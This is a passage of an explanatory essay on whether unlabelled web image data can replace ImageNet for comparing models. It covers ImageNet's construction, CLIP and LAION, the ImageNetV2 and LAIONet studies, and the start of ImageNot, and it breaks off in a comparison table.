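# Can Unlabelled Web Data Replace a Curated Benchmark? ImageNet, LAIONet and ImageNot

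## What ImageNet is, and what a stand-in for it would have to do

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million for training and 150,000 for testing. Each photograph has one label, such as "whippet" or "screwdriver", which people checked by hand. For most of the 2010s, ImageNet was the main benchmark for computer image recognition. Researchers trained a model on the training photographs, tested it on new ones, and published its accuracy, the share it labelled correctly. An annual competition used the same data. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won by about 11 percentage points, and most of the field soon switched to networks of that kind. The competition's scoring allowed five guesses per photograph, and by that measure the error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026),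 a philosophical study of such tests.

ImageNet needed a large paid workforce. The web holds billions of images that already come with some text, though nobody has checked it. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) used these images and their text to build a dataset of ImageNet's size, with different classes and no human labels. They found that the main model designs of the ImageNet years ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. If their result holds more widely, much of the labour that went into ImageNet was unnecessary for at least one of its uses, comparing models. A dataset that can replace ImageNet for one use may still fail for another.

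### How researchers made ImageNet

Luccioni, in *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, counts nine versions of ImageNet. Deng, Dong and colleagues (*ImageNet*, 2009) started the wider database at Princeton, and it had grown to 14,197,122 images by August 2014. The competition has used a 1,000-class set since 2012. Researchers who write of "a model trained on ImageNet" typically mean the 2012 set, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out, and "ImageNet" has that meaning from here on.

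ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database of English that groups words by meaning. Its basic unit is the synset, which is one sense of a word with its synonyms and a short definition. "Crane" the bird and "crane" the machine are different synsets, so they are separate classes in ImageNet. WordNet also arranges synsets in a tree, so that a husky is a kind of working dog, a working dog is a kind of dog, and so on up to mammal. Deng and colleagues wanted to illustrate most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun synsets with 500 to 1,000 clean photographs each.

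ImageNet's creators began by entering every synonym in each synset into image search engines. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so they also added words from the parent synset ("whippet" became "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave more than 10,000 candidates per synset on average, but most were useless because only about 10% of image search results at the time showed what the query named.

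Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then sorted the candidates. A worker saw a batch of images with the synset's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the images that contained the object. Workers make mistakes, and they disagree more over fine distinctions, so several of them voted on each image. The number of votes varied. For every synset, Deng and colleagues first took a random sample of images, had at least ten workers vote on each, and worked out from those votes how much confidence a given tally deserved. Two yes votes with no dissent meant a 97% chance that an image really showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. A third yes raised the figures to 99% and 90%. For the remaining images they collected votes only until the confidence passed a preset threshold. With a threshold of 95%, say, two workers could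 settle a cat and three could not settle a Burmese cat. (Some later accounts give ten workers per image for the whole dataset. That number holds only for the first sample.)

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the competition's organisers chose 1,000 classes from this database. For the first competition, in 2010, they picked synsets at random and removed obscure ones by hand. No synset could be an ancestor of another, so "dog" and "husky" could not both be classes. In 2011 they changed 321 synsets. They dropped some, such as "New Zealand beach", because the competition had begun to ask for positions as well as names, and these were hard to locate within a picture. In 2012 they replaced 90 synsets with dog breeds, to test whether models could tell very similar classes apart. That brought the number of breeds to 120, about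 one class in eight, which is a larger share than a general survey of the visible world would give them. The list has stayed the same since.

The 2012 set has 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so researchers normally report accuracy on the validation images when working outside the competition. PASCAL VOC, the leading earlier competition, had 20 classes and 19,737 images in 2010.

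Deng and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the labels. They sampled 80 synsets from the wider database, at every depth of the tree, and had a separate group of people check the images. On average, 99.7% were labelled correctly. The sample came only from mammals and vehicles, two of the database's twelve branches at the time. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 of the competition's test images and found 5 errors, again an accuracy of 99.7%.

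The 99.7% is best read, though, as the share of images that contain the labelled object somewhere. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes that workers only had to confirm a proposed label and saw no alternatives. A photograph of a keyboard on a desk could therefore pass as either "desk" or "keyboard". Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet images have more than one plausible label. The share of images for which a person would have picked the given label out of the 1,000 is probably lower than 99.7%.

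### Image-text pairs, CLIP and LAION

A dataset builder can use text that people have already written for other reasons instead of paying workers. Many web pages give an image an alt-text, a short description that screen-reading software reads aloud to blind users and search engines use for indexing. The image and its alt-text form an image-text pair, and the text serves as the image's caption.

Web text of this sort is plentiful but unreliable. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) found that only 15 million of the 100 million photographs in a public collection had a title or description in ordinary English. Many of the others had a camera's file name as their title.

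Radford and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, built a model called CLIP that scores how well a text and an image match. One half of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other half turns a text into a list of the same length. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists. For an image embedding u and a text embedding v,

score = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where the top is the sum of the entry-by-entry products and the bottom is the product of the two lengths. The score is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

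CLIP trains on batches of N real pairs, each an image and a text that appeared together on a web page, so nobody had to label anything. Pairing every image in a batch with every text gives N² combinations, of which N are real and N² − N are wrong. Training adjusts both halves of CLIP so that the real combinations score high and the wrong ones low. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which give over a billion combinations each.

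CLIP is not entirely independent of ImageNet, however. Radford and colleagues gathered its 400 million training pairs by searching for texts that contained one of about 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query. They included every WordNet synset among the queries, so people steered the training data towards the same dictionary that supplied ImageNet's classes. This matters whenever someone uses CLIP to pick images and then describes the result as free of human choice.

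OpenAI released CLIP but not its training data, so LAION, a non-profit group, set out to build an open equivalent. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) started with images that had alt-text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed duplicates and pairs with fewer than 5 characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data, then discarded pairs with a CLIP score below 0.3. They chose that cut-off by inspecting examples, but nobody checked the pairs individually. About 413 million pairs remained.

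*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) repeated this on a larger scale, with cut-offs of 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for everything else. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) explains that the CLIP filter is the main filtering step in this kind of pipeline. Here it removed around 90% of some 50 billion pairs, leaving 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion have English captions. Both LAION sets consist of links, captions and scores, and users download the images themselves. Investigators later found illegal images in LAION-5B, but the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still names the LAION family as the most common open replacement for CLIP's private data.

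People kept roughly a tenth of the search results for ImageNet, and a model made a similar cut for LAION, but the two cuts select for different things. ImageNet workers confirmed that a named object was in the picture. A high CLIP score means that the caption suits the picture, and a suitable caption need not name any object. For example, one photograph of Tokyo in LAION-5B has the caption "pink, japan, aesthetic image". Anyone who wants to build a classification dataset from LAION still has to choose a list of classes and a rule for assigning captions to them.

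### Order, scores and usefulness for training

A stand-in for ImageNet might match it in three ways. It might reproduce the order of models, so that a design which beats another on ImageNet also beats it on the new dataset. That is enough for a researcher deciding which design to develop further. It might reproduce the scores, so that a model with 80% on ImageNet also gets about 80% on the stand-in. Someone who wants to know how often a piece of software will be wrong needs the scores, not just the order. Or it might be as useful for training, so that models trained on it do as well on another task as models trained on ImageNet.

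A dataset can do one of these and not the others. Here is an invented example, with accuracies in per cent:

| Model | ImageNet | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 62 |
| B | 80 | 55 |
| C | 76 | 58 |
| D | 60 | 41 |

Every score falls by between 18 and 25 points, so the new dataset can't be used to estimate these models' accuracy on ImageNet. The order is nearly the same, with A still first and D still last, but B and C have changed places.

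Kendall's rank correlation measures this by comparing the order of each pair of models on the two datasets. Four models form six pairs. Five pairs are in the same order on both datasets and one is not, so the correlation is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The correlation is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when they are exactly opposite.

Other measures give higher values for the same table. Spearman's rank correlation, which uses the squared differences in rank, gives 0.80. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves and measures how close the points lie to a straight line, gives 0.96. A researcher could report a correlation of 0.96 and still give the wrong answer about B and C, which may be the only comparison anyone cared about. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the models are far apart than when they are close. D trails the next model by 16 points on ImageNet and by 14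 on the new dataset, so almost any reasonable test would put it last.

Researchers can fill in a table like this with either of two experiments. In one, they run models already trained on ImageNet on new photographs of the same classes, which shows whether those particular models keep their ranking. In the other, they train each design from scratch, meaning from random starting weights, on the new dataset and test it on a held-out part of that dataset. This shows whether the designs would have ranked the same if the field had developed around another dataset. When the classes differ, only the second experiment works, because a model trained on ImageNet has no output for "cleats", which is a class in ImageNot.

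Such a table doesn't show whether a dataset is useful for training. A test set with ten photographs per class might rank models correctly and still be much too small to learn from. Conversely, data can be good for training without being a reliable test. CLIP learned from 400 million unchecked image-text pairs from the web and matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, without using any of ImageNet's training images. Radford and colleagues thus showed that the pairs were good training material, but not that they could be used to grade models.

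### From a test score to a claim about image recognition

Researchers built ImageNet to learn something about image recognition in general. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues distinguish between a learning problem and a task. A learning problem is a particular dataset plus a way of scoring. A task is more abstract, such as recognising what is in a photograph, and many learning problems can represent the same task. External validity is the extent to which progress on one learning problem carries over to other learning problems and to the task.

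Freiesleben and Zezulka break that question into steps. They compare a benchmark to an intelligence test. The score is a measurement, and any conclusion drawn from it needs further assumptions, which one should write down and check. Bolder conclusions need more assumptions. They consider three inferences for ImageNet.

Generalisation is the inference from results on the test images to results on further images of the same kind. It is sound if the test data are independent of the model, are drawn independently from a single source, and are numerous enough. In the invented table, the 3-point gap between B and C could be luck on a test set of 500 images, where a score near 55% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. On 50,000 images the standard error is about 0.2 points, so the gap is almost certainly not luck. ImageNet is large enough, but its independence from the models is doubtful because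 researchers spent years adjusting their designs in response to results on the same images. When another group rebuilt the test set following the original procedure, accuracies dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models stayed much the same.

Extrapolating from ImageNet to other datasets requires that performance stay similar across the datasets and class lists of interest, and that results under one scoring method be informative about results under others. Scores extrapolate badly, since even small changes to the images can cut accuracy sharply. Freiesleben and Zezulka find substantial support for extrapolating model rankings across a broad range of image-classification datasets, and the rankings are also largely the same whether a model gets one guess or five.

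Conceptualisation is the step from datasets to the task itself. It requires that the learning problem captures the essentials of the task, that the images represent the classes properly, and that the scoring reflects what it means to do well. These conditions are judged more by argument than by measurement. ImageNet's weak point is that each image has a single label. The five-guess rule was meant to compensate, but it gives odd results. On a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model gets full marks for guessing miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan. It gets none for guessing two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, even if the dog is sitting in a street with all of those things in view.

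Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are poor evidence about error rates on image classification in general, but that the order of models on ImageNet is much better supported. That seems right, with two reservations. First, part of their evidence is ImageNot itself, so their conclusion is not independent confirmation of ImageNot's findings. Neither is the view of Moritz Hardt, ImageNot's co-author, who calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Second, the order does not carry over to every dataset. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) reports that designs that did well on ImageNet tended to do badly on a dataset called Powerline.

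For comparing model designs, Salaudeen and Hardt suggest, there is perhaps "nothing all that special about ImageNet other than its scale and diversity". Scale is the number of images and classes, and diversity is how much the images differ within and between classes. They hold that neither the particular list of classes nor the workers' votes gave ImageNet its value for this purpose, which is a stronger claim than that models keep their ImageNet ranking on other datasets. They do not offer ImageNot as a replacement for ImageNet, and they do not address what a score implies about a model's abilities.

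## ImageNetV2 and LAIONet: ImageNet rebuilt by annotators and by captions

Salaudeen and Hardt's claim covers both ImageNet's list of classes and its human checking. Two earlier datasets keep the classes and change only how the images were chosen, which makes it easier to see what the checking did. ImageNetV2 is the rebuilt test set on which models lost 11 to 14 points but kept much the same order, and people checked its images by the original method. For LAIONet, a program picked images from LAION-400M by their captions. Both studies tested models already trained on ImageNet and did not retrain the designs on other data.

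### ImageNetV2: the same procedure a second time

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether years of adjusting models to the same validation images had inflated the models' scores. They collected 10,000 new images, ten for each class.

The ImageNetV2 team repeated ImageNet's original steps as closely as they could. ImageNet's validation images come almost entirely from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, so they searched Flickr for the synonyms in each synset. They took pictures mostly from the year after the 2012 data came out, because ImageNet might already have used the best of the older ones. They sorted the results by upload date rather than relevance, because Flickr's relevance ranking might rely on models trained on ImageNet and so favour pictures that such models classify easily. The searches returned 208,145 candidate images.

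Mechanical Turk workers then checked the candidates in grids of 48. As in the original task, the instructions were to ignore clutter and leave out drawings and paintings. At least ten workers judged each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of those workers who marked it, so it is 0.7 if seven out of ten did. Recht and colleagues mixed original validation images into every grid so that they had selection frequencies for old and new images from the same workers.

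Recht and colleagues needed these figures for each class because agreement varied between classes. Workers nearly always agreed about "African elephant", but they often confused "nail", which in ImageNet means the fastener, with fingernails. The researchers divided the range from 0 to 1 into five bands, measured the share of each class's original images in each band, and drew the class's ten new images in the same proportions. Finally, they checked the whole set themselves and replaced bad images, which took 33 rounds. In one round, about half of the "great white shark" images showed museum models or statues.

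They ran more than 60 models on the new images, and every one lost accuracy. Here are seven of them, with first-guess accuracy in per cent:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Rank on ImageNet | Rank on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A (large) | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 30 | 30 |
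| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 65 | 65 |

Fisher vectors predate AlexNet, and the rest are neural networks. The models rank in almost the same order on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, but their scores are lower. PNASNet and NASNet swapped places, but they were only 0.4 points apart on ImageNet, and each new score has a margin of error of about 0.9 points. The best model's five-guess accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which is roughly what five years of research had gained.

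The scores fell in a very regular way. For the neural networks, a straight line fits well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet would score about 68.6% on ImageNetV2, and a model with 60% would score about 46.4%. Later models gained slightly more on the new images than on the old ones. If researchers had fitted their models to the old images, as some suspected, the later models should have gained less on the new images, because they came out of more rounds of adjustment.

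A further experiment supports the same conclusion. Recht and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 five times, each time holding back a different 50,000 of the training images and training on the validation images instead. Its five-guess accuracy on the held-back images was about 92.6%. A normally trained copy scored 92.5% on the validation images and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. So the validation images were about as easy for the model as other ImageNet images. Neither result rules out every kind of overfitting. Reuse of the test set might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, and the slope would not show this. Researchers may also have fitted their designs to the training images.

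### How the order can survive when the scores fall

Recht and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model in which all scores fall and the order stays the same. Each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. At τ = s the chance is one half, and it rises as the image gets easier. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy on the whole set is

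accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(1 + σ²))

A more skilled classifier has higher accuracy whatever μ and σ are, so the classifiers rank in the same order on every test set. A harder test set has a higher μ, which lowers every classifier's accuracy.

Suppose σ is 1 on both test sets and the mean difficulty is 0.5 higher on the new one. A classifier with 80% accuracy on the old set then gets 68.7% on the new one, and a classifier with 60% gets 46.0%. The straight line fitted to the real results gives 68.6% and 46.4%, so a modest, uniform rise in difficulty is enough to produce the results Recht and colleagues saw.

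They offer this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It assumes that all classifiers find the same images hard. If one classifier were better with sketches and another with photographs, a single skill number could not describe both, and a test set with more sketches could reverse their ranking. The assumption is more plausible for the neural networks in this experiment, which had similar designs and all learned from the same training images, than for models with different training data.

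### Noisy votes and most of the missing accuracy

The size of the fall is odd. Recht and colleagues found that workers marked the original validation images 71% of the time and the new images 73%, so the new images should, if anything, have been slightly easier.

Recht and colleagues had built two other versions of the new test set from the same pool of candidates. For one they accepted only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and for the other they took the ten most frequently selected images in each class.

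| Version of ImageNetV2 | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to ImageNet | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Top ten per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

They had reviewed all three versions by hand and removed wrong labels, but accuracy still differs by about 14 points between the first and the last. That gap is as wide as the range of scores among all the neural networks they tested that beat AlexNet. An ImageNet score thus depends heavily on how much agreement the dataset's builders demanded, and a small error in matching selection frequencies could lower accuracy by several points.

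Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found such an error in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would select it. The errors in these estimates do not average out when one matches images from two sources.

An invented example shows why. Suppose every image is either clear, with a true selection frequency of 0.9, or doubtful, with 0.5. Among fresh candidates from Flickr only 20% are clear. Among ImageNet's images, which have already passed one round of checking, 80% are. Now take one image from each source that got exactly 8 votes out of 10. A clear image gets 8 votes with probability 0.194 and a doubtful one with probability 0.044. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the Flickr image is clear is

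(0.2 × 0.194) / (0.2 × 0.194 + 0.8 × 0.044) = 0.52

Swapping 0.8 and 0.2 in the same calculation gives 0.95 for the ImageNet image. The average true selection frequency of such images is 0.71 for Flickr and 0.88 for ImageNet. With the same votes, the Flickr image is more likely to be a doubtful one that received a high share of votes by chance.

Collecting more votes per image reduces the problem but does not remove it. Engstrom and colleagues work through a simplified case in which the matched dataset behaves like a mixture, with a share n/(n + k) resembling ImageNet and the remaining k/(n + k) resembling the unfiltered candidates. Here n is the number of workers per image, and k depends on how selection frequencies are spread. With k = 4, ten workers leave 29% of the matched dataset effectively unfiltered, and 40 workers leave 9%.

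To see whether this had happened in practice, Engstrom and colleagues showed each image in ImageNetV2 and part of ImageNet to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. Both figures are higher than Recht and colleagues', probably because Engstrom and colleagues admitted only workers with a good record. But the order has reversed, and ImageNetV2's images are now less clear than ImageNet's. Recht and colleagues' original votes show the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues redid the matching with five of the votes per image instead of ten, the loss of accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

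They then estimated what accuracy would have been if the true selection frequencies had matched. Reweighting the new images by the 40 fresh votes cut the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Because 40 votes are still somewhat noisy, they also applied the jackknife, a standard correction that repeats the calculation leaving out one worker at a time. This reduced the gap to 4.6 points. Fitting a statistical model to the true selection frequencies reduced it to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. On that estimate, about 8 of the 11.7 points come from the matching rather than from the models doing worse on new images. The exact figure depends on the fitted model, but even the crudest correction removes half of the gap.

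The remaining 3.6 points may have several causes. Some workers mark more images than others do, whatever the class, which adds noise that the correction doesn't account for. Two groups of workers, years apart and perhaps with different standards, also approved ImageNet's images, while only the later group approved the new ones. The rest could be a real difference between the photographs, or overfitting.

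The correction also lowers the slope of the line from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. Recht and colleagues had counted a slope above 1 as evidence against overfitting, and that evidence is now much weaker. A slope of 1 still means that each point gained on ImageNet came with about a point on new images, so there is no sign of diminishing returns. The corrected scores still lie close to a line. The two groups disagree about the scores, but the order of the models is the same under both analyses.

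### Building LAIONet from captions

ImageNetV2 keeps human checking, so it can't show what ImageNet would have looked like without human checks. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2025) tried to find out by searching the captions of LAION-400M for ImageNet's classes. They present the resulting dataset, LAIONet, as a tool for studying ImageNet, not as a new benchmark or training set. Salaudeen and Hardt later adapted the method for ImageNot.

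Shirali and Hardt began with plain word matching, keeping every caption that contained at least one of a synset's synonyms. About 21 million of the 400 million captions did.

However, a matching word may have the wrong meaning. WordNet defines ImageNet's class "cougar" as a large American feline resembling a lion, and gives "puma" as a synonym. On the web, "puma" usually refers to the sportswear brand. With word matching alone, much of the "cougar" class would be shoes and shirts.

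To deal with this, they next compared the meaning of each caption with that of the synset. They joined the synset's name and definition into a short text, embedded that text and the caption with CLIP's text encoder, and took the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. This comparison doesn't use the image. A caption about a wild cat in the mountains scores high against the definition of "cougar", and a caption about running shoes scores low. When Shirali and Hardt sorted the "puma" images by this similarity, the lowest group mostly showed the brand, and the animal became more common as the similarity rose.

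They kept captions with a similarity of at least 0.82. A higher cut-off would have left many classes without images, and a lower one would have let in more captions that used the class name in the wrong sense. They then dropped images that matched more than one class and images that LAION had tagged as unsafe. They also used text-recognition software to drop images with the class name written in them, because a caption may repeat the words in a picture without describing any object. This filter removed 1.1% of the images.

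LAIONet has 822,000 images in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Class sizes vary widely because some things appear on the web far more often than others. About 30% of the classes have fewer than 75 images, 10% have fewer than 13, and 5% have fewer than 6. Shirali and Hardt's main accuracy figure gives every class the same weight, as ImageNet's does, so each of the few dozen classes with only a handful of images counts as much as a class with thousands. Individual scores for the smallest classes mean little, but the average over all 915 classes is much steadier.

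### How ImageNet's models do on LAIONet

Shirali and Hardt tested four families of neural network in various sizes, from ResNets to more recent designs. Accuracy was 5 to 12 points lower on LAIONet than on ImageNet. When they weighted the classes by their frequency in LAIONet, accuracy dropped another 5 to 10 points, partly because the models tended to do worse on the more common classes. These drops are of the same order as those on ImageNetV2, although the two datasets were built in very different ways.

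Shirali and Hardt were not studying rankings, and they plot each model's two scores without giving a rank correlation. Freiesleben and Zezulka count LAIONet among the datasets on which scores fall and rankings stay stable. The range of the losses supports this for models whose ImageNet scores are far apart. If every model loses between 5 and 12 points, two models that differ by more than 7 points on ImageNet cannot change places, but closer models can. Networks first trained on the larger ImageNet database, which has about 22,000 classes, lost slightly less than the others, so a few of them may have overtaken models that scored slightly higher on ImageNet.

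The accuracy gaps between models may also have changed. Most of the highly accurate models lost at least 10 points, which suggests that the models that lost less were mostly weaker ones. If so, better models have a smaller lead on LAIONet than on ImageNet, whereas on ImageNetV2 they kept or slightly extended their lead. LAIONet is therefore reasonable evidence for the broad order of these models, but weak evidence for how models with similar accuracy rank.

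Shirali and Hardt used CLIP to check whether accuracy fell because the new images were harder to recognise or had wrong labels. CLIP compared each image with the name and definition of every class and picked the best match. Its accuracy on ImageNet and LAIONet differed by only about 2 points. Shirali and Hardt concluded that LAIONet's images are not harder in general, and looked for another difference between the datasets.

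LAIONet and ImageNet differ in how alike the images within a class are. A class's intra-class similarity is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of each pair of its images, and a low value means a varied class. In almost two-thirds of the classes, LAIONet's images were significantly less alike than ImageNet's. The models also tended to recognise fewer of LAIONet's images in the classes where LAIONet was more varied than ImageNet.

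Individual classes illustrate this variety. ImageNet's pillows are mostly rectangular, and models trained on them have trouble with other shapes. The models also have trouble with boletes, a kind of mushroom, when someone is picking one or it is in a frying pan, and they miss many Egyptian cats that are statues or paintings.

### Why captions let in more varied images

Shirali and Hardt trace the difference to what information the person or program had when selecting images. Suppose ten web pages each have a photograph captioned "our brown hen". A program that reads only captions must take all ten photographs or none. If it takes them, it gets the one with the hen behind a fence and the one with the hen at the far end of the garden. An annotator who sees the photographs can keep the six with a whole hen in the middle and reject the other four.

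In symbols, let X be the image, T its text and S the decision to select it. In LAIONet, S depends on T alone. Once the text is given, the fact that an image was selected therefore carries no further information about the image:

p(X | T, S = 1) = p(X | T)

Shirali and Hardt call the caption an information bottleneck. Anything the caption leaves out, such as the angle, the light or the background, cannot influence selection. In ImageNet, selection also depends directly on X because people looked at the images, so the equation no longer holds. Selection can then favour images that annotators find easy to confirm.

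Even given the equation, LAIONet is a fair sample of how each class looks on the web only if the captions that pass the filter do not go with one particular type of picture. Shirali and Hardt expect this to be roughly true because they did not search for visual descriptions. But a caption that closely resembles a dictionary definition is probably more common in an encyclopaedia or on a stock-photo site than under a holiday snapshot.

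The selection also depends partly on the image, because CLIP's filtering of LAION-400M may have removed some unusual pictures of hens before Shirali and Hardt began. Both effects would probably make LAIONet less varied, so they are unlikely to explain why it is more varied than ImageNet.

### Tests of the explanation

ImageNet's workers certainly looked at the images. What needs testing is how much that mattered, and Shirali and Hardt offer three pieces of evidence.

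They began with the three versions of ImageNetV2, which differ in how much agreement Recht and colleagues required between workers. If looking at images reduces variety, stricter agreement should reduce it more, and it did. The version with an average selection frequency of 0.73 was about as varied as LAIONet. The versions with 0.85 and 0.93 were progressively less like LAIONet and more like ImageNet.

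This is the most direct of the three tests, because the candidates and the workers were the same and only the strictness of selection changed. The bias that Engstrom and colleagues identified barely weakens it, because the argument depends only on the direction of the change, not on exact selection frequencies. By Recht and colleagues' figures, ImageNet has a selection frequency of 0.71, so it should resemble the most varied version, but it doesn't. Engstrom and colleagues' corrected figures fit the explanation better, because in them workers agree more about ImageNet's images than about that version's.

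Shirali and Hardt's next test used ImageNet-Captions, a dataset in which other researchers had recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for about a third of ImageNet's images. If ImageNet's images had been selected by text alone, each image's text should match its class. Most texts did, but a substantial minority had little similarity to the class's name and definition. For these, on average at least 5% of the other synsets matched the text better than the correct one did, so something other than the recovered text must have led to the images' selection.

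That conclusion is sound but limited. It shows that text alone didn't determine which images were selected, which nobody would dispute for a dataset with human annotators, but not how much variety the annotators removed. It also doesn't separate their effect from that of the search engines, which may have used image features in their ranking. The search engines may also have used more text than researchers could recover years later.

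The remaining test measures the difference by matching each recovered ImageNet text to the LAION-400M image with the most similar caption, keeping the image only if the similarity was at least 0.7. In almost 70% of the classes, the new images were significantly more varied than ImageNet's. They should have been about as varied if only text had mattered in selecting ImageNet's images.

But a similarity cut-off of 0.7 allows quite loose matches, which add variety of their own. When Shirali and Hardt raised the cut-off, the new images became more like ImageNet's, although a difference remained over the range their data let them test. LAION-400M is too small to supply near-identical captions for most of the texts, so they suggest repeating the test on LAION-5B. ImageNet-Captions also comes from Flickr, where people mostly post photographs, while LAION comes from the whole web, including product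 pictures and graphics. Some of the extra variety may come from this difference in sources rather than from the absence of annotators.

### CLIP as both selector and measuring tool

CLIP is also used at too many stages of this work. It filtered LAION-400M, its text encoder selected the captions for LAIONet, and its image encoder measured how varied the images were. Both encoders together produced the finding that LAIONet is no harder than ImageNet. Because the two encoders were trained together, captions that CLIP places close to a definition probably tend to come with images that it also places close to that definition. CLIP would then do well on LAIONet whether or not the images were easy for other models. Shirali and Hardt acknowledge this and advise caution about the 2-point difference.

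They repeated the selection with MPNet, a text-only model. A cut-off of 0.58 on MPNet's scale gave 831,000 images in 938 classes. Models trained on ImageNet lost 10 to 15 points of accuracy on these images, and more than 70% of the classes were significantly more varied than in ImageNet, so the main findings do not depend on using CLIP to choose the captions. The larger drop in accuracy is consistent with the suspicion that CLIP had picked somewhat easy images, but MPNet may also have let in more mislabelled ones. Its "hen" class, for example, includes female ducks.

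MPNet replaces CLIP only in choosing the captions. Variety was still measured with CLIP in both versions, and LAION-400M was itself filtered with CLIP. Measuring variety with an image model unrelated to CLIP would be more informative than trying another text model.

In another check, Shirali and Hardt kept only the 50 images in each class whose captions were most similar to the class definition, which brought LAIONet close to ImageNet's validation set in size and balance. The well-performing models still lost 7 to 10 points, so the drop is not simply due to borderline captions or a few very large classes.

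### The price of human checking

Wrongly labelled images can make a class look more varied than it is, and this happens in some LAIONet classes. ImageNet's "brass" means a memorial plate, but the LAIONet images show brass objects in general. ImageNet's "grille" is the one on the front of a car, and LAIONet includes other kinds. A model's failures on these images are due to the labels. Shirali and Hardt report that recognition collapsed in only a very small share of classes, but smaller numbers of wrong images in other classes would be hard to notice. They inspected examples by hand and did not measure the label error rate, so we don't know exactly how much of LAIONet's extra variety is real.

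Recht and colleagues reviewed every image in all three versions of ImageNetV2 and removed the mislabelled ones. The version with the least agreement between workers was still about as varied as LAIONet, so correct labels and varied images can evidently go together. Keeping only the images that most workers confirm reduces variety because it removes many correct images along with the mistakes.

Part of the loss was deliberate, because ImageNet's instructions told workers to reject drawings and paintings. Some of the hens and cats that models miss in LAIONet are drawings or paintings, and their absence from ImageNet is a fault only if a test of object recognition should include such images. But no instruction excluded oddly shaped pillows or mushrooms in a pan.

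Human checking therefore makes a dataset more accurate but less diverse, and the lost diversity is easy to overlook because the result looks clean. The loss seems to matter little for ranking models, since the ranking on ImageNet largely held on less strictly chosen images. It is a serious problem for estimating how often a model will be wrong on ordinary pictures, because ImageNet's scores are too high.

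Shirali and Hardt recommend choosing images by a short description when diversity matters. Recht and colleagues suggest paying experts to label test sets, so that difficult images can stay in with correct labels. Test sets are small enough to make this affordable. The two proposals would work well together. Researchers would choose images by their captions, and annotators would correct the labels without removing images they find untypical.

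## ImageNot: new classes, no human labels, the same order of models

ImageNetV2 and LAIONet keep ImageNet's classes, and researchers used both to test models trained on ImageNet's photographs. If the models rank in the same order on these datasets, the reason may be what they learned from ImageNet rather than how good their designs are. Salaudeen and Hardt therefore built ImageNot, a dataset with other classes, and trained every design on it from scratch. Their 2024 paper compared six designs, and they extended this to nine in a December 2025 revision.

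### What earlier tests had in common with ImageNet

Earlier tests shared up to five things with ImageNet: the images, their source, the classes, the human labelling and the trained models. Any of these might explain why models kept their order. Some tests only alter ImageNet's own test photographs, as ImageNet-C does by adding blur and other kinds of damage. ImageNetV2 and LAIONet change more, but only ImageNot changes all five.

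| Test | New images | New source | New classes | No human labelling | Designs trained again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | no | no | no | no | no |
| ImageNetV2 | yes | no | no | no | no |
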